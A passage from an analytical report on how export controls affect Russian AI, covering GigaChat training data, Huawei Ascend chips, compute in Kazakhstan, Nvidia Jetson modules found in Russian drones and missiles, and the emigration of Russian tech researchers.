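Rosneft, the state oil company, has objected to an even stricter requirement, that only Russian companies develop and train neural networks, using Russian data sets. It called this technically unfeasible, according to the Reuters article in Charter97. Sberbank and Yandex have shown that Russian companies can do the training, but the data is a bigger problem. *GigaChat Family* describes a collection of 4.4 trillion tokens of web text that is 64 per cent English and only 26 per cent Russian. The Russian part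 comes to about 1.2 trillion tokens, a small fraction of the 20 trillion planned for GigaChat 4. Even Sberbank's own models fail the requirement if "Russian data sets" means text in Russian, but it is much easier to meet if the term means collections that Russian companies put together.

The law requires both sovereign and national models to generate their answers in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. A developer who wants either status can download a Chinese model but cannot serve it from rented accelerators abroad.

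## Checking whether Chinese chips and data centres abroad fill the gap

Downloaded models still need accelerators to run, and Russia gets Nvidia accelerators mostly in small lots. It could also buy Chinese-designed accelerators or rent accelerators in a third country. Either route would help only if spare hardware is available, its owner will sell or rent it to Russians, and Russian engineers can run their models on it.

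### No Russian accelerator to fall back on

Russian rules require government information systems and critical infrastructure to run on domestic equipment. The working group that proposed an exception for foreign accelerators in October 2026 attached conditions, which Jin (2026) describes in *В России хотят разрешить чипы Nvidia для госструктур и критической инфраструктуры*. The Ministry of Industry and Trade would first have to confirm that no product in the Russian registers had the required characteristics. The buyer would then declare the foreign hardware and agree security measures with the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. According to Jin, a specialized application needs dozens or hundreds of accelerators, while a system built on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters needs thousands.

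The exception would let officials buy accelerators but would not increase the number entering the country. If state bodies used the same middlemen as private companies, the shortage outside government would get worse. CNews reported that the working group also warned that foreign hardware may not be compatible with Russian software.

Russia's own chip factories will not fill the gap soon. In January 2026 Sberbank paid 27 billion roubles ($356 million) for 41.9 per cent of Element, which makes about half of Russia's microelectronics, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*. The same money would have bought about 10,000 accelerators at $35,000 each, if Sberbank could have obtained them. Element mostly makes chips for defence and industry. The article gives Russia's target for 2030 as 65-nanometre production, which is even less ambitious than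 the 28 nanometres that To Vima reported. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of accelerators, uses a 7-nanometre-class process.

### Sberbank's search in China

On 20 May 2026, during President Putin's visit to Beijing, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, told Russian state television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips, Reuters reported. He did not say which chips, but Tom's Hardware thought Huawei's Ascend 950 family was the most likely. Six months later, a person with knowledge of the discussions told Reuters they had been inconclusive, according to AsiaOne. This account comes from one anonymous source, and both sides would have reasons to keep a deal quiet.

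Huawei has few AI chips to spare. Epoch AI estimates that it will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined rated speed of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. That is less than 4 per cent of the computing power that Nvidia will ship. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Huawei is using up a stockpile of foreign memory this year. If it then had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

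Chinese companies want more accelerators than Huawei can make. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has ordered $5.6 billion of one model of Huawei's Ascend chip, and Alibaba and Tencent are also buying. Huawei's large data centres are modest by American standards. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates from satellite images of cooling equipment that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 per cent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects China's shortage to get worse because demand is growing fast.

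But Russia needs far fewer chips than China does. One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output would be 15,000 chips, equivalent on paper to 8,800 H100s. That would nearly double Sberbank's reported computing power, even if the bank's 9,000 GPUs are all H100s. At $20,000 each, Epoch AI's assumed price for the better version of the Ascend 950, the 15,000 chips would cost $300 million, about 5 per cent of ByteDance's order. China's shortage doesn't rule out a sale of that size, but Huawei would have to keep a Chinese customer waiting and would probably want a commercial or political reason to do so.

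### Why Chinese factories avoid Russian designs

Since TSMC stopped making their processors, the Russian chip designers Baikal and MCST have looked for help in China. The Tom's Hardware article *Russian Government Mulls Chinese Foundries, State Aid to Evade US Sanctions* reported that Moscow was considering subsidies that might help them move production there. It was unclear whether SMIC and Hua Hong, two large Chinese chipmakers, would take the risk.

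American law gives Chinese chip factories a strong reason not to supply Russia. The foreign direct product rule can cover them just as it covers TSMC's factories. Urusov writes that in March 2022 Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, threatened to essentially shut SMIC down if it supplied Russia. That October the United States also barred American companies and citizens from helping Chinese factories make chips at 16 nanometres or finer. Baikal's new server chip needed a 16-nanometre process. Epifanova found the same caution in Chinese technology more widely, with smaller companies selling to Russia while Beijing held back in the most advanced fields.

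Russian orders are also small. In 2022 Russian manufacturers produced 23,000 computers, servers and storage systems with Russian-designed chips, according to Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering ‘Russian’ Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* (2022). The minister for digital development said the number would have been much higher if the finished processors had arrived. Even an order for 300,000 processors, the number of Baikal chips stranded in Taiwan, would have given SMIC little reason to risk its whole business.

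These reasons to refuse may be weakening somewhat. The research company Exovera's *Baikal Chipmaker* (2025) cites recent indications that Baikal was restarting production outside Russia, possibly at SMIC. Another Russian company, Tramplin Electronics, markets a processor called Irtysh based on a design from China's Loongson, according to Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions*. Starting from a Chinese design allowed Tramplin to avoid the problem of finding a factory for a Russian one. Like Baikal's existing chips, the Irtysh is not an accelerator.

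The same article describes a case that may make Chinese suppliers less afraid of sanctions. In spring 2026 the EU sanctioned Yangzhou Yangjie Electronic, a Chinese chipmaker, as part of a package against Russia. About a month later, the European Commission proposed a nine-month exemption because European carmakers had warned that they could run out of chips within weeks. Western carmakers don't depend on Huawei in the same way, but Huawei has been under heavy American restrictions for years and has less left to lose than SMIC had in 2022. However, Huawei relies on SMIC to make its Ascend chips, so sanctions against SMIC would threaten Huawei too.

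### Moving models off Nvidia's software

A Russian company that obtained Huawei's Ascend chips would also need software that runs on them. A language model's code calls kernels, small programs for steps such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and engineers write each kernel for a particular kind of chip. Developers who use Nvidia's accelerators rely on the kernels and tools in CUDA, Nvidia's software, while Ascend chips need Huawei's equivalent, CANN.

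To move GigaChat to Ascend chips, Sberbank's engineers would have to find or write a version of every kernel the model uses and check that each gives the same results within rounding error. They would then have to rearrange the work to suit the chips' memory and links, or the chips would stand idle much of the time. Training is harder to move than inference because it needs additional kernels for updating the parameters, and a small numerical fault can ruin a run weeks after it starts.

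Epoch AI has described the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. It expected Chinese developers to keep training with Western chips for at least the next few years whenever they could get them. Progress has been faster on inference. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei announced that all its large Ascend systems could already run it, the South China Morning Post reported. *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026), published on the Chinese local government site eHangzhou, describes this as a departure from developers' almost exclusive reliance on CUDA.

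Regular use by customers is stronger evidence than an announcement that a chip can run a model. DeepSeek reported such use in December 2026, when it said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to the technology news site TechNode. There is less evidence about training. Huawei said that its processors had played a part in training V4, but Quartz (2026) notes that outsiders do not know how large a part.

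Sberbank could probably reuse some of this work. GigaChat 4 already uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, and DeepSeek has published the code it uses to run its models on Ascend chips. A copy of GigaChat 4 that needs two H100 servers would fit on eight of the better Ascend 950s, which have 144 gigabytes of memory each.

Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's Ascend 950 does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Tom's Hardware places the 950 between the H100 and its successor, the H200, in inference. Both estimates can be right if the Ascend runs a model in a 4-bit format, which doubles its speed and which the H100's hardware does not support.

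Price could make up for the lower speed. Nvidia's B300 delivers 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar as the better Ascend 950, by Epoch AI's figures, but the two are level on memory speed per dollar. Memory speed matters more when a model is writing its answers. If a Russian buyer paid a 50 per cent mark-up for smuggled B300s but got Ascends at the Chinese price, each dollar spent on Ascends would buy one and a half times as much memory speed. The advantage would disappear if Chinese middlemen charged the same mark-up.

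A Russian test supports the same conclusion. CNews' *ИТ-холдинг «Т1» проверил более 20 ИИ-моделей на альтернативах Nvidia* (2026) reports that T1, a Russian IT group, tried more than 20 AI models on alternatives to Nvidia in 2026. T1 says that choosing hardware to suit the task cut the cost of inference by a factor of 2 to 2.5 in some cases, and that mixing Nvidia and Chinese accelerators lets a company expand during the shortage. T1 sells IT services, and "some cases" may mean the most favorable ones. The test is still good evidence that Russian engineers can get Chinese accelerators working, but it doesn't show that Russian companies can buy enough of them, since a test needs only a few servers.

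Russian companies had not switched to Chinese chips in large numbers by 2025. Nvidia-based cards made up about 84 per cent of Russian accelerator sales by volume that year, according to figures from the Russian analysts TAdviser, quoted by Tom's Hardware, so Chinese makers had at most about 16 per cent. The market was worth 62.7 billion roubles, or roughly $800 million, several times what Yle traced in nearly five years. But the best-selling model was the RTX 4060, a cheap gaming card, so the total is a poor guide to how many data-centre accelerators were sold.

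Interest has grown since then. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026), which introduces a comparison of Chinese accelerators, describes Russian companies as suffering "microchip hunger". Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, told Tom's Hardware that Russia's arms makers can still afford Western chips for particular weapons, but its civilian technology companies cannot. He considers Chinese hardware their most economical option.

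### Permission to compute abroad

Renting computing power abroad avoids the need to bring hardware across the border or buy it through middlemen. A Russian developer could send training data to a foreign data centre, run the job there and download the finished parameters. GigaChat 4's parameters would fit on a single large disk drive.

Chinese companies have access in 2026 to foreign cloud services equivalent to about a million H100s, according to ServerNews, a Russian site that cites the South China Morning Post. That is more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make this year can provide. Russian companies would find it harder to rent computing power abroad. Many foreign providers will sign a contract with a Chinese technology company, but Sberbank, for example, is under sanctions.

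On 2 November 2026, Putin signed a decree that lets a government commission authorize the use of foreign data centres with the FSB's consent, according to Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026). The decree also orders the owners of private data centres to reserve a tenth of their available space and capacity for the state. It followed Ukrainian drone strikes on data centres belonging to Yandex, Sberbank and the social media company VK.

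The decree that Reuters described as allowing Russian companies to use data centres abroad gives them only a limited permission. Open Systems, a Russian technology publisher, explains that the permission is temporary and is meant to keep Russian information resources running. A bank could cite that purpose to move its payment service out of range of drones, but it would have a harder time arguing that a three-month training run for a new model qualified. The new AI law also requires inference for "sovereign" and "national" models to run inside Russia.

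Sberbank and Yandex have not said publicly whether they will move anything abroad. The decree removes a Russian obstacle for whoever gets permission, but they still need a foreign owner of accelerators who will take them as a customer.

### The scale of Kazakhstan's order

Kazakhstan is the most discussed candidate. On the day Sberbank launched GigaChat 4, Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told Putin in Moscow that Russian companies could rely on his country's "comprehensive assistance". He said Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in the Kazakh market. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Gref often visits the Kazakh capital and regularly discusses AI with Tokayev.

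A month earlier, Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial group, had announced a $2 billion AI centre during a visit by Nvidia's chief executive. Freedom Holding's head, Timur Turlov, said the company was already ordering a first cluster of up to 300 servers with B300 chips. At eight chips per server, the cluster would have up to 2,400 chips. Cottier and Bye rate a B300 at about 2.5 H100s, so the cluster would have the computing power of up to about 6,000 H100s.

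Turlov put the investment at "hundreds of millions of dollars", at least about twice the value of the €100 million of Nvidia goods that Yle traced to Russia. His figure covers a whole cluster, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in hardware. At Epoch AI's price of about $40,000 each, the 2,400 chips alone would cost $96 million, a little less than Yle's total.

A second Kazakh project is much larger. Kazakhstan's AI minister says the Data Center Valley, a complex in the coal-mining city of Ekibastuz, will run 100,000 Nvidia chips, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. The prime minister has announced that the site has 300 megawatts of power available and could expand to a gigawatt. If each chip were as powerful as a B300, a tenth of the complex would equal 25,000 H100s.

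The table compares these sources of compute, again assuming that accelerators reach 40 per cent of their peak speed in training. Ascend chips may well fall short of that.

| Hardware | Equivalent in H100s | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sberbank's reported stock, if all H100s | 9,000 | 325 days | Reported by one unnamed expert |
| One per cent of Huawei's 2026 output | 8,800 | 332 days | Hypothetical purchase |
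| Freedom's full order | 6,000 | 488 days | Announced in October 2026 |
| A tenth of the Data Center Valley | 25,000 | 117 days | Under construction |

Freedom's cluster would be too small to train a frontier model quickly, but in about 24 days it could complete a training run as large as the one planned for GigaChat 4 (4.9 × 10²⁴ operations). At $3 an hour per H100 equivalent, the rent would be about $10 million, which Sberbank could easily afford.

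No source shows that any Russian company has used Freedom's cluster or arranged to use it. Freedom announced the order only in October, so the servers may not be running yet.

### Why Kazakhstan might turn Russians away

The US government controls the supply of chips to these projects. Kazakhstan's two national supercomputers run on Nvidia's H200s, and the first started late because the country had to wait for a US export licence. Such a licence can specify who may use the chips and for what, and the US government can attach further conditions. A ban on Russian customers would make it illegal to rent them computing time. Without one, the owner might be free to rent time to some Russian companies, although serving Sberbank could still bring secondary sanctions. Sending the servers to Russia would break existing rules whatever the licence said.

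The United States can also punish a breach by refusing the next licence. The Data Center Valley needs more than 40 times as many chips as Freedom has ordered, so Kazakhstan would be risking its largest AI project for a much smaller one. Firebird, the valley's developer, is American, so US sanctions law binds it directly.

Freedom has its own reasons to be cautious. Turlov, who was born in Russia, renounced his Russian citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties with the country. His company, Freedom Holding Corp., says it provides financial services in 21 countries. A financial group cannot operate internationally if banks are afraid to deal with it. A training run for Sberbank would bring in about $10 million but put a $2 billion project at risk.

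The Kazakh government wants AI to become an export industry and reduce the country's dependence on oil, which RUSI puts at about half of exports. Kazakhstan could earn money by renting accelerators to Russians. But it has joined Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI and supply chains, and relies on American companies for cloud services and for the open-weight models behind its own Kazakh-language ones. It has also joined a rival Chinese organization. RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported in September 2026 that Washington was signalling that Kazakhstan might not be able to belong to both. The dispute concerned China, but it shows that the United States is watching what Kazakhstan does with its technology.

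Kazakhstan also has reasons not to offend Moscow. Its trade with Russia is approaching $30 billion a year, according to The Astana Times' *Tokayev, Putin Focus on AI Cooperation as Bilateral Trade Nears $30 Billion* (2026), and Tokayev calls Yandex the biggest employer in the country. Openly refusing to serve Russian companies would be awkward, so the government may prefer to welcome them in general terms and rely on American licences to block their access to the accelerators.

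Russian companies that already operate in Kazakhstan would be the hardest to exclude from data centres there. A local subsidiary could rent accelerators to improve its Kazakh taxi or delivery service, then send the trained model to its parent in Moscow. The data centre's owner would see only a Kazakh customer running a large calculation.

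## Checking military uses that need few chips

A shortage of data-centre accelerators barely affects drones that recognize targets, because each drone runs a small trained model on an embedded AI module, a low-power computer that fits in one hand. The module needs no connection to a data centre, so jamming the drone's radio doesn't stop it from recognizing targets. Small image-recognition models also take far less compute to train than large language models.

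Most of the Nvidia parts that Ukrainian investigators have recovered from Russian weapons are Jetson modules, according to Jackson's *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (2026), an article by an American lawyer. Nvidia sells these modules for robots and factory automation, and schools use them too. The one in Russia's V2U attack drone costs $249, according to iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV*.

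### What modules and clusters cost

A server full of accelerators costs about a thousand times as much as one of the $249 modules. In 2024 an Indian pharmaceutical company shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia within five months, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). They were worth about $300 million, or $270,000 each.

Those servers also make the low end of the earlier range, about a thousand accelerators since the invasion, look too low. According to trade records, 998 of them contained H100s, and the price suggests eight in each, or about 8,000 in all. Yle's total for all Nvidia goods is little more than a third of what these servers cost, perhaps because a search for Nvidia products misses accelerators inside servers declared as Dell's.

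The table compares the cost of modules for drones with that of accelerators for training, assuming one $249 module per drone and $35,000 per accelerator. OSW, a Polish research centre, reported that Russia used 894 strike drones over two nights in December 2025. By August 2026 Russia was reportedly planning to make 11,000 in a month, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components*.

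| Purchase | Number | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modules for the drones used over two nights | 894 | $0.2 million |
| Modules for a month's planned production | 11,000 | $2.7 million |
| Modules for a year at that rate | 132,000 | $33 million |
| H100s to train GigaChat 4 in 90 days | 1,600 | $56 million |
| H100s for a frontier run in 90 days | 32,500 | $1.1 billion |

Russia probably puts Nvidia modules in only some of its drones. Equipping all of them would cost $33 million a year, but all the Nvidia goods Yle traced were worth an average of about $23 million a year. Either most drones have no Nvidia module, or many modules arrive by routes that Yle's records don't cover.

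Modules are useful even in small lots, unlike accelerators for a training run. A factory that orders a thousand and receives 300 can still equip 300 drones. Sellers also have little chance of telling a drone maker's agent from a robotics company. Nvidia said that used Jetsons are available from many resellers and that it cannot track products after selling them, according to OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile*.

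### What Ukraine has found in the wreckage

GUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, publishes a database of foreign parts found in Russian weapons. Jackson writes that it held 6,377 component records for 214 weapons in mid-November 2026. Nine of the records, about one in 700, list Nvidia as the manufacturer. Those nine are for parts in the Lancet and V2U attack drones, the Geran-2 (Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed), several reconnaissance drones and the S-71M cruise missile. Reports of Yle's December 2026 investigation, including AIAIAI.FYI's *Yle probe finds 300+ firms shipped $108 million of Nvidia chips* (2026), also give a count of nine.

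The missile is the clearest evidence that hardware gets past the controls. TechSpot reports that investigators dated its module to March 2025, three years after the invasion began. Nvidia had left Russia before it released that model, so the part cannot have come from pre-war stock.

Nvidia modules can reach Russia inside other companies' products, as in the V2U drone. Its computer is a Chinese Leetop A203 built around a Jetson Orin, and most of the drone's other parts are Chinese, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*. A customs declaration for that computer might not list Nvidia. Other shipments are easier to trace, and Jackson cites customs data showing that $17.6 million of Nvidia goods, including Jetson systems, entered Russia through Hong Kong in the last five months of 2023.

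The finds prove that parts get through, but not how many. As Jackson points out, the nine records are not a count of weapons. One record could represent a single missile or thousands of drones that use the same part. GUR's database, *Components in the aggressor's weapon*, listed 4,876 components in June 2025. It has grown since then partly because investigators have done more work, so its growth is not a reliable measure of how many parts get through either.

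To estimate the share of the arsenal with AI modules, investigators would need to know how many wrecks they had opened. If they examined 200 randomly chosen Geran-2s and found modules in ten, they could estimate the share at about 5 per cent. But investigators have good reason to look first at new and unusual weapons, which are the most likely to contain an AI computer.

Finding a computing module in a weapon also does not show what the weapon used it for. GUR said only that the missile's module "may indicate" the use of AI, according to *Nvidia Jetson Microcomputer Found in Russia's New Monokhrom Missile* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian military's news agency, ArmyInform. The evidence on the V2U is stronger. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that intercepted V2Us lacked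 the communication parts an operator would need to control them. The missing parts, together with the drones' computing hardware and behaviour in combat, make it likely that the drones chose targets themselves.

Jackson also describes a New York Times investigation from August 2026 into Molniya drones with Jetson modules. Ukrainian officials linked one of the drones to a strike on a petrol station that killed three civilians, and investigators concluded that the drones they examined made the final targeting decision without human approval. The fact-checking site Snopes found no credible evidence that the report was false, but did not rate it because Russian forces had not confirmed it.

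### How widely Russia uses AI weapons

The Jamestown Foundation says the Russian military fits cheap airframes with commercial AI hardware, mainly so they can find targets despite jamming. It concludes that sanctions, and smuggled hardware that Russia "cannot scale", have limited the country's AI, but it also describes battlefield automation on an industrial scale. Both can be true if the limit is on large models and the automation is in drones.

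Its evidence that target recognition is widespread is weaker. An unnamed source in the defence industry told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that all new drone models in the combat zone can lock on to targets automatically, but arms makers have an interest in making that claim. Four months later, T2COM (2025), a US Army command, called Russia's deployment of AI weapons "varied, but insufficient". It found that Russia had used AI on the battlefield mainly to analyse data, with mixed results in other uses.

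Russia has thus kept using AI in drones, and has probably expanded that use since 2022. The controls have failed to stop it, although most Russian drones still fly without AI.

### What the controls still cost the military

A part that gets past sanctions can still cost more, arrive late or be worse than the one Russian engineers wanted. Most evidence of these effects concerns war-critical goods in general, and AI modules are a tiny part of that trade.

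Ball bearings are a clear example because customs offices record both their value and their quantity. From 2021 to 2024, China's exports of them to Russia rose by 76 per cent in value but fell by 13 per cent in quantity, so the unit price doubled (Fortune, 2025). The figures come from Korhonen and Simola's *From sanctions to price surges* (2025), a Bank of Finland study that concludes that sanctions have effectively limited Russia's access to critical goods. Russian arms factories were expanding over those years, so they probably did not want fewer bearings, though civilian factories may have.

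Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) are more doubtful about the sanctions' effect. In *Working Around Sanctions*, they found that countries without sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply for two thirds of strategic products. Russia's import prices jumped by 15.7 per cent in the second quarter of 2022, but its new suppliers were cheaper than the old ones, which might mean lower quality. The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to, because "replaced" can refer to value or quantity. The value of China's bearing sales to Russia rose above its earlier level, but Russia got fewer bearings.

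The Kyiv School of Economics' tracker shows that the cost depends heavily on the product. Risinger and Hilgenstock report that computer-controlled machine tools, which arms factories use to make precise parts, are the only group of listed goods that Russia now imports in larger amounts than before the controls, even at China's fourfold price. But when suppliers outside China are included, Russia pays less than world prices for the listed communications equipment. The tracker also shows no immediate rise in Chinese mark-ups after the United States threatened foreign banks in December 2023.

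None of these figures is for AI modules alone. But if middlemen charged four times the list price, a $249 module would cost about $1,000, and the modules for a month's 11,000 drones would cost $11 million instead of $2.7 million. That increase is unlikely to stop a state that can make so many drones. The same mark-up on the 1,600 H100s for GigaChat 4 would add $168 million to their cost.

Evidence of lower-grade parts in Russian weapons is mixed. The V2U's largely Chinese contents suggest that Russian designers can build a new drone around the parts they can get. For older weapons, they seem to prefer the original parts. B4Ukraine's *78% of Iskander Navigation Microelectronics Are US-Origin* gives the American share in the navigation system of one of Russia's main ballistic missiles. Some of those parts may predate the war, so the figure does not measure recent imports. If designers could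 no longer get Jetsons, they would probably switch to Chinese modules, which would take time because they would have to rewrite and test their software. Price data cannot show how long such a redesign takes or how long a factory waits for parts.

Some analysts think shortages have made Russian weapons better. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published by the US Army War College, describes steady upgrades to the Lancet and the Zala reconnaissance drones that work with it as "innovation driven by constraint". The upgrades include software that detects and tracks targets. But Ukrainian jamming gave Russia a strong reason to develop such software whether or not it could import chips freely. With easier access to modules, Russian engineers might have made the same improvements sooner.

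### Military tasks that need more computing

Armies also want AI that reads intercepted messages, combines reports from many sources and suggests plans. These tasks need larger models, which run on data-centre accelerators, so the controls are more likely to limit them.

The Russian military's own assessment fits that expectation. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that the military rates its computer vision and signal analysis at 6 to 9 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven use). Natural-language processing is only at 1 to 3, according to *Russian command and control transitioning toward AI-enabled warfare*, Security Careers Help's summary of the study.

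A shortage of accelerators is only one possible reason for that gap. Suppose an intelligence office wants to use GigaChat 4 to process a million intercepted messages a day, each 500 tokens long. Each day's messages would take about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. Five H100s running at 10 per cent of their peak speed could do that in a day, though 16 are needed to hold one copy of the model. Sberbank alone may have hundreds of times that many GPUs. Chips would become a serious limit if the army wanted to use large models to analyse thousands of hours of drone video, or to handle long planning tasks for every headquarters at once.

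The army's organization may be a bigger obstacle. CSIS's *Russia's Cap on Partner Aid* finds that Russian forces easily absorb foreign equipment that replaces familiar tools, but struggle to use Chinese intelligence for targeting because of language barriers, poor training and incompatible systems. They would probably have some of the same problems using intelligence produced by an AI model. Russia has made faster progress with narrower software. According to CSIS, one program, Glaz/Groza, turns drone footage into targeting data and has cut the time from detection to impact from hours to minutes.

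Very little is publicly known about the computers behind the army's larger AI projects. The Jamestown Foundation describes the Delta Sprut XL, a Russian server for up to 20 Nvidia H200s, but its article does not show that the military has bought any. The foundation also reports that Russia's armaments programme for 2027 to 2036 calls for AI in command systems, air defence and nuclear forces, but these plans are not evidence that Russia has the chips to carry them out.

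Some military work can also use accelerators abroad. In September 2026 Anthropic reported two Russian cases of people using its Claude models to write weapons software, including freelancers working on a swarm of autonomous attack drones, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. A ban on shipping chips to Russia could not have stopped them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers activity the company detected and disrupted, so it cannot show how many others went unnoticed.

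## Separating the effect of sanctions from other causes

Drones barely need data-centre accelerators, so the argument that the controls limit Russian AI depends on large models. Russia's large models trail the best in the world by one to two years, but they might have trailed even without the controls. Since 2022 Russia has also lost engineers and investors, and in October 2026 it lost parts of several data centres.

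The right comparison for the chip controls is a Russia that can buy accelerators freely but still has the war, the emigration and the sanctions on its banks. At Sberbank's AI conference in November 2026, President Putin named electricity, power grids and the "complex component base" as bottlenecks and said that overcoming them would take massive investment, AsiaOne reports. Of these, the chip controls cover only the components. Putin did not list emigration or drone strikes, both of which follow from his decision to invade.

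### Where Russia stood in 2021

Before the ban, Yandex's supercomputer Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world. It has since fallen into the second hundred, and Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) links this fall to the difficulty of updating it under sanctions. Any machine falls in the ranking as newer ones appear, but Chervonenkis was still the most powerful publicly known Russian supercomputer in October 2026, so either nobody in Russia had built a faster one or its owner had not disclosed it.

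Russian researchers were also well connected. *Frontlines and faultlines* (Ding, 2026) reports that Russia had a fairly balanced exchange of scientists with other countries before the war. Its source is *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia* (Subbotin and Aref, 2020), which tracked researchers' moves through their publications. Computer science may have been an exception, because an earlier study cited in the 2020 paper found that most of the computer scientists who left had not come back. An AI expert close to Sberbank's team told Dobrynin that Russia had a chance of becoming one of the world leaders in image generation.

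Russia's weaknesses also predate the chip ban. Its research spending has barely changed as a share of its economy since 2010, and in 2023 it was 0.94 per cent of GDP, against 2.6 per cent in China, according to the Atlantic Council. Russia had also damaged its own supercomputer industry. T-Platforms, which came under US sanctions in 2013, got off the American blacklist, but Russian prosecutors then charged its founder, Vsevolod Opanasenko, over a supply of cheap computers for traffic-police exams. *Sanity Check* (2024), an investigation by the independent Russian science publication T-invariant, calls the case fabricated and says he had been living with it for five years, which means it began about three years before the chip ban.

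### Emigration

Maksut Shadaev, the minister for digital development, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, 10 per cent of the total, left Russia in 2022. He added that 80 per cent of them still worked for the Russian market from abroad, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023). On those figures Russian employers lost only about 20,000 people, though a minister has reason to play down the loss. Anna Fedosova, who worked in Russian technology and now runs a start-up in Prague, told the Wall Street Journal that 70 to 80 per cent of Russia's most talented AI workers had left (To Vima). Her figure is an impression, and it may be too high because an emigrant is likely to know many other emigrants.

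Data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, give a firmer estimate. Wachs (2022), in *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, followed 15,543 very active developers whose profiles listed a location in Russia in February 2021. By November 2022, 11.1 per cent of them listed a new country, against 2.8 per cent of developers from ten other countries in the region. A further 13.2 per cent of the Russian developers had deleted their location or entered one that does not exist, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison group. If the war explains these differences, it drove out between 8 and 19 per cent of the Russian developers, depending on how many of those who hid their location had left.

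The developers who left had been more active than those who stayed and had worked with more people, so Russia lost more skill than the percentages suggest. Some of the best teams nearly dissolved. Many of the people behind Kandinsky, Sberbank's image generator, left soon after its launch in summer 2022. One of them joked to Dobrynin's source that almost all of Russia's best specialists in the field were now in one rented flat in Yerevan. About half the professors in St Petersburg State University's faculty of mathematics and computer science left within a year, according to T-invariant's *How Russian mathematics lost to the war*.

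Fedosova's figure may be right for teams like these, but it is hard to believe for the whole field. Sberbank still had enough engineers to build GigaChat 4. Skoltech, a technical university near Moscow, says its researchers have had more than 300 papers at leading AI conferences since 2020, about a fifth of the Russian total (Skoltech, 2026). That implies around 1,500 papers for the whole country, although some date from before the war.

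Academics have left Russia more slowly than programmers. *The impact of Russia-Ukraine conflict on international migration of Russian‐affiliated researchers* (Lovakov, 2025) estimates that Russia lost about 0.8 per cent of its active researchers each year from 2022 to 2024, or about 2.4 per cent in total. Computer science was among the hardest-hit fields. The Moscow Times' *At Least 2.5K Scholars Left Russia Since Ukraine Invasion* (2024) reports that at least 2,500 scholars left in the first two years. Both counts are probably too low, because they come from databases that register a move only when a scholar publishes from a new address or updates a profile.

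The timing of the departures suggests that a lack of chips caused few of them. Wachs looked at the GitHub profiles in June 2022, before Russia began to mobilize reservists, and again in November, after it had. The share of Russian developers listing a new country exceeded the comparison group's by 5.1 percentage points in June and by 8.3 points in November. About three fifths of the extra moves came before mobilization, and all came before the release of ChatGPT set off the worldwide rush for accelerators. Wachs names economic sanctions, fear of conscription and opposition to the war as likely motives, but the profiles don't show which of these led a developer to leave.

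Losing contact with foreign colleagues probably mattered more to Russian researchers than losing hardware. T-invariant describes the sudden end of international contacts as a clear signal to active mathematicians, whose work depends on such contacts. Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023) reports that the number of papers by Russian authors in one British physics conference series fell from nearly 6,000 in 2021 to 1,023 in 2022. Foreign institutions cut these ties because of the invasion, and would have done so even if Nvidia had kept selling to Russia.

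Few emigrants have returned. The Bell's *Are Russia's war emigrants heading home?* estimates that at least 650,000 Russians of all professions had left and stayed away by July 2024, and cites research showing that no more than 8 per cent have come back since the summer of 2023. People who left to avoid the army would be unlikely to return just because accelerators became cheaper.

The formula for software progress that Tadepalli used for Anthropic allows a rough comparison of lost people with lost chips:

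| Loss | Fall in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent of researchers (the official figure) | 6 per cent |
| 75 per cent of researchers (the middle of Fedosova's range) | 53 per cent |
| 84 per cent of research compute (the Journal's estimate for chip imports) | 56 per cent |

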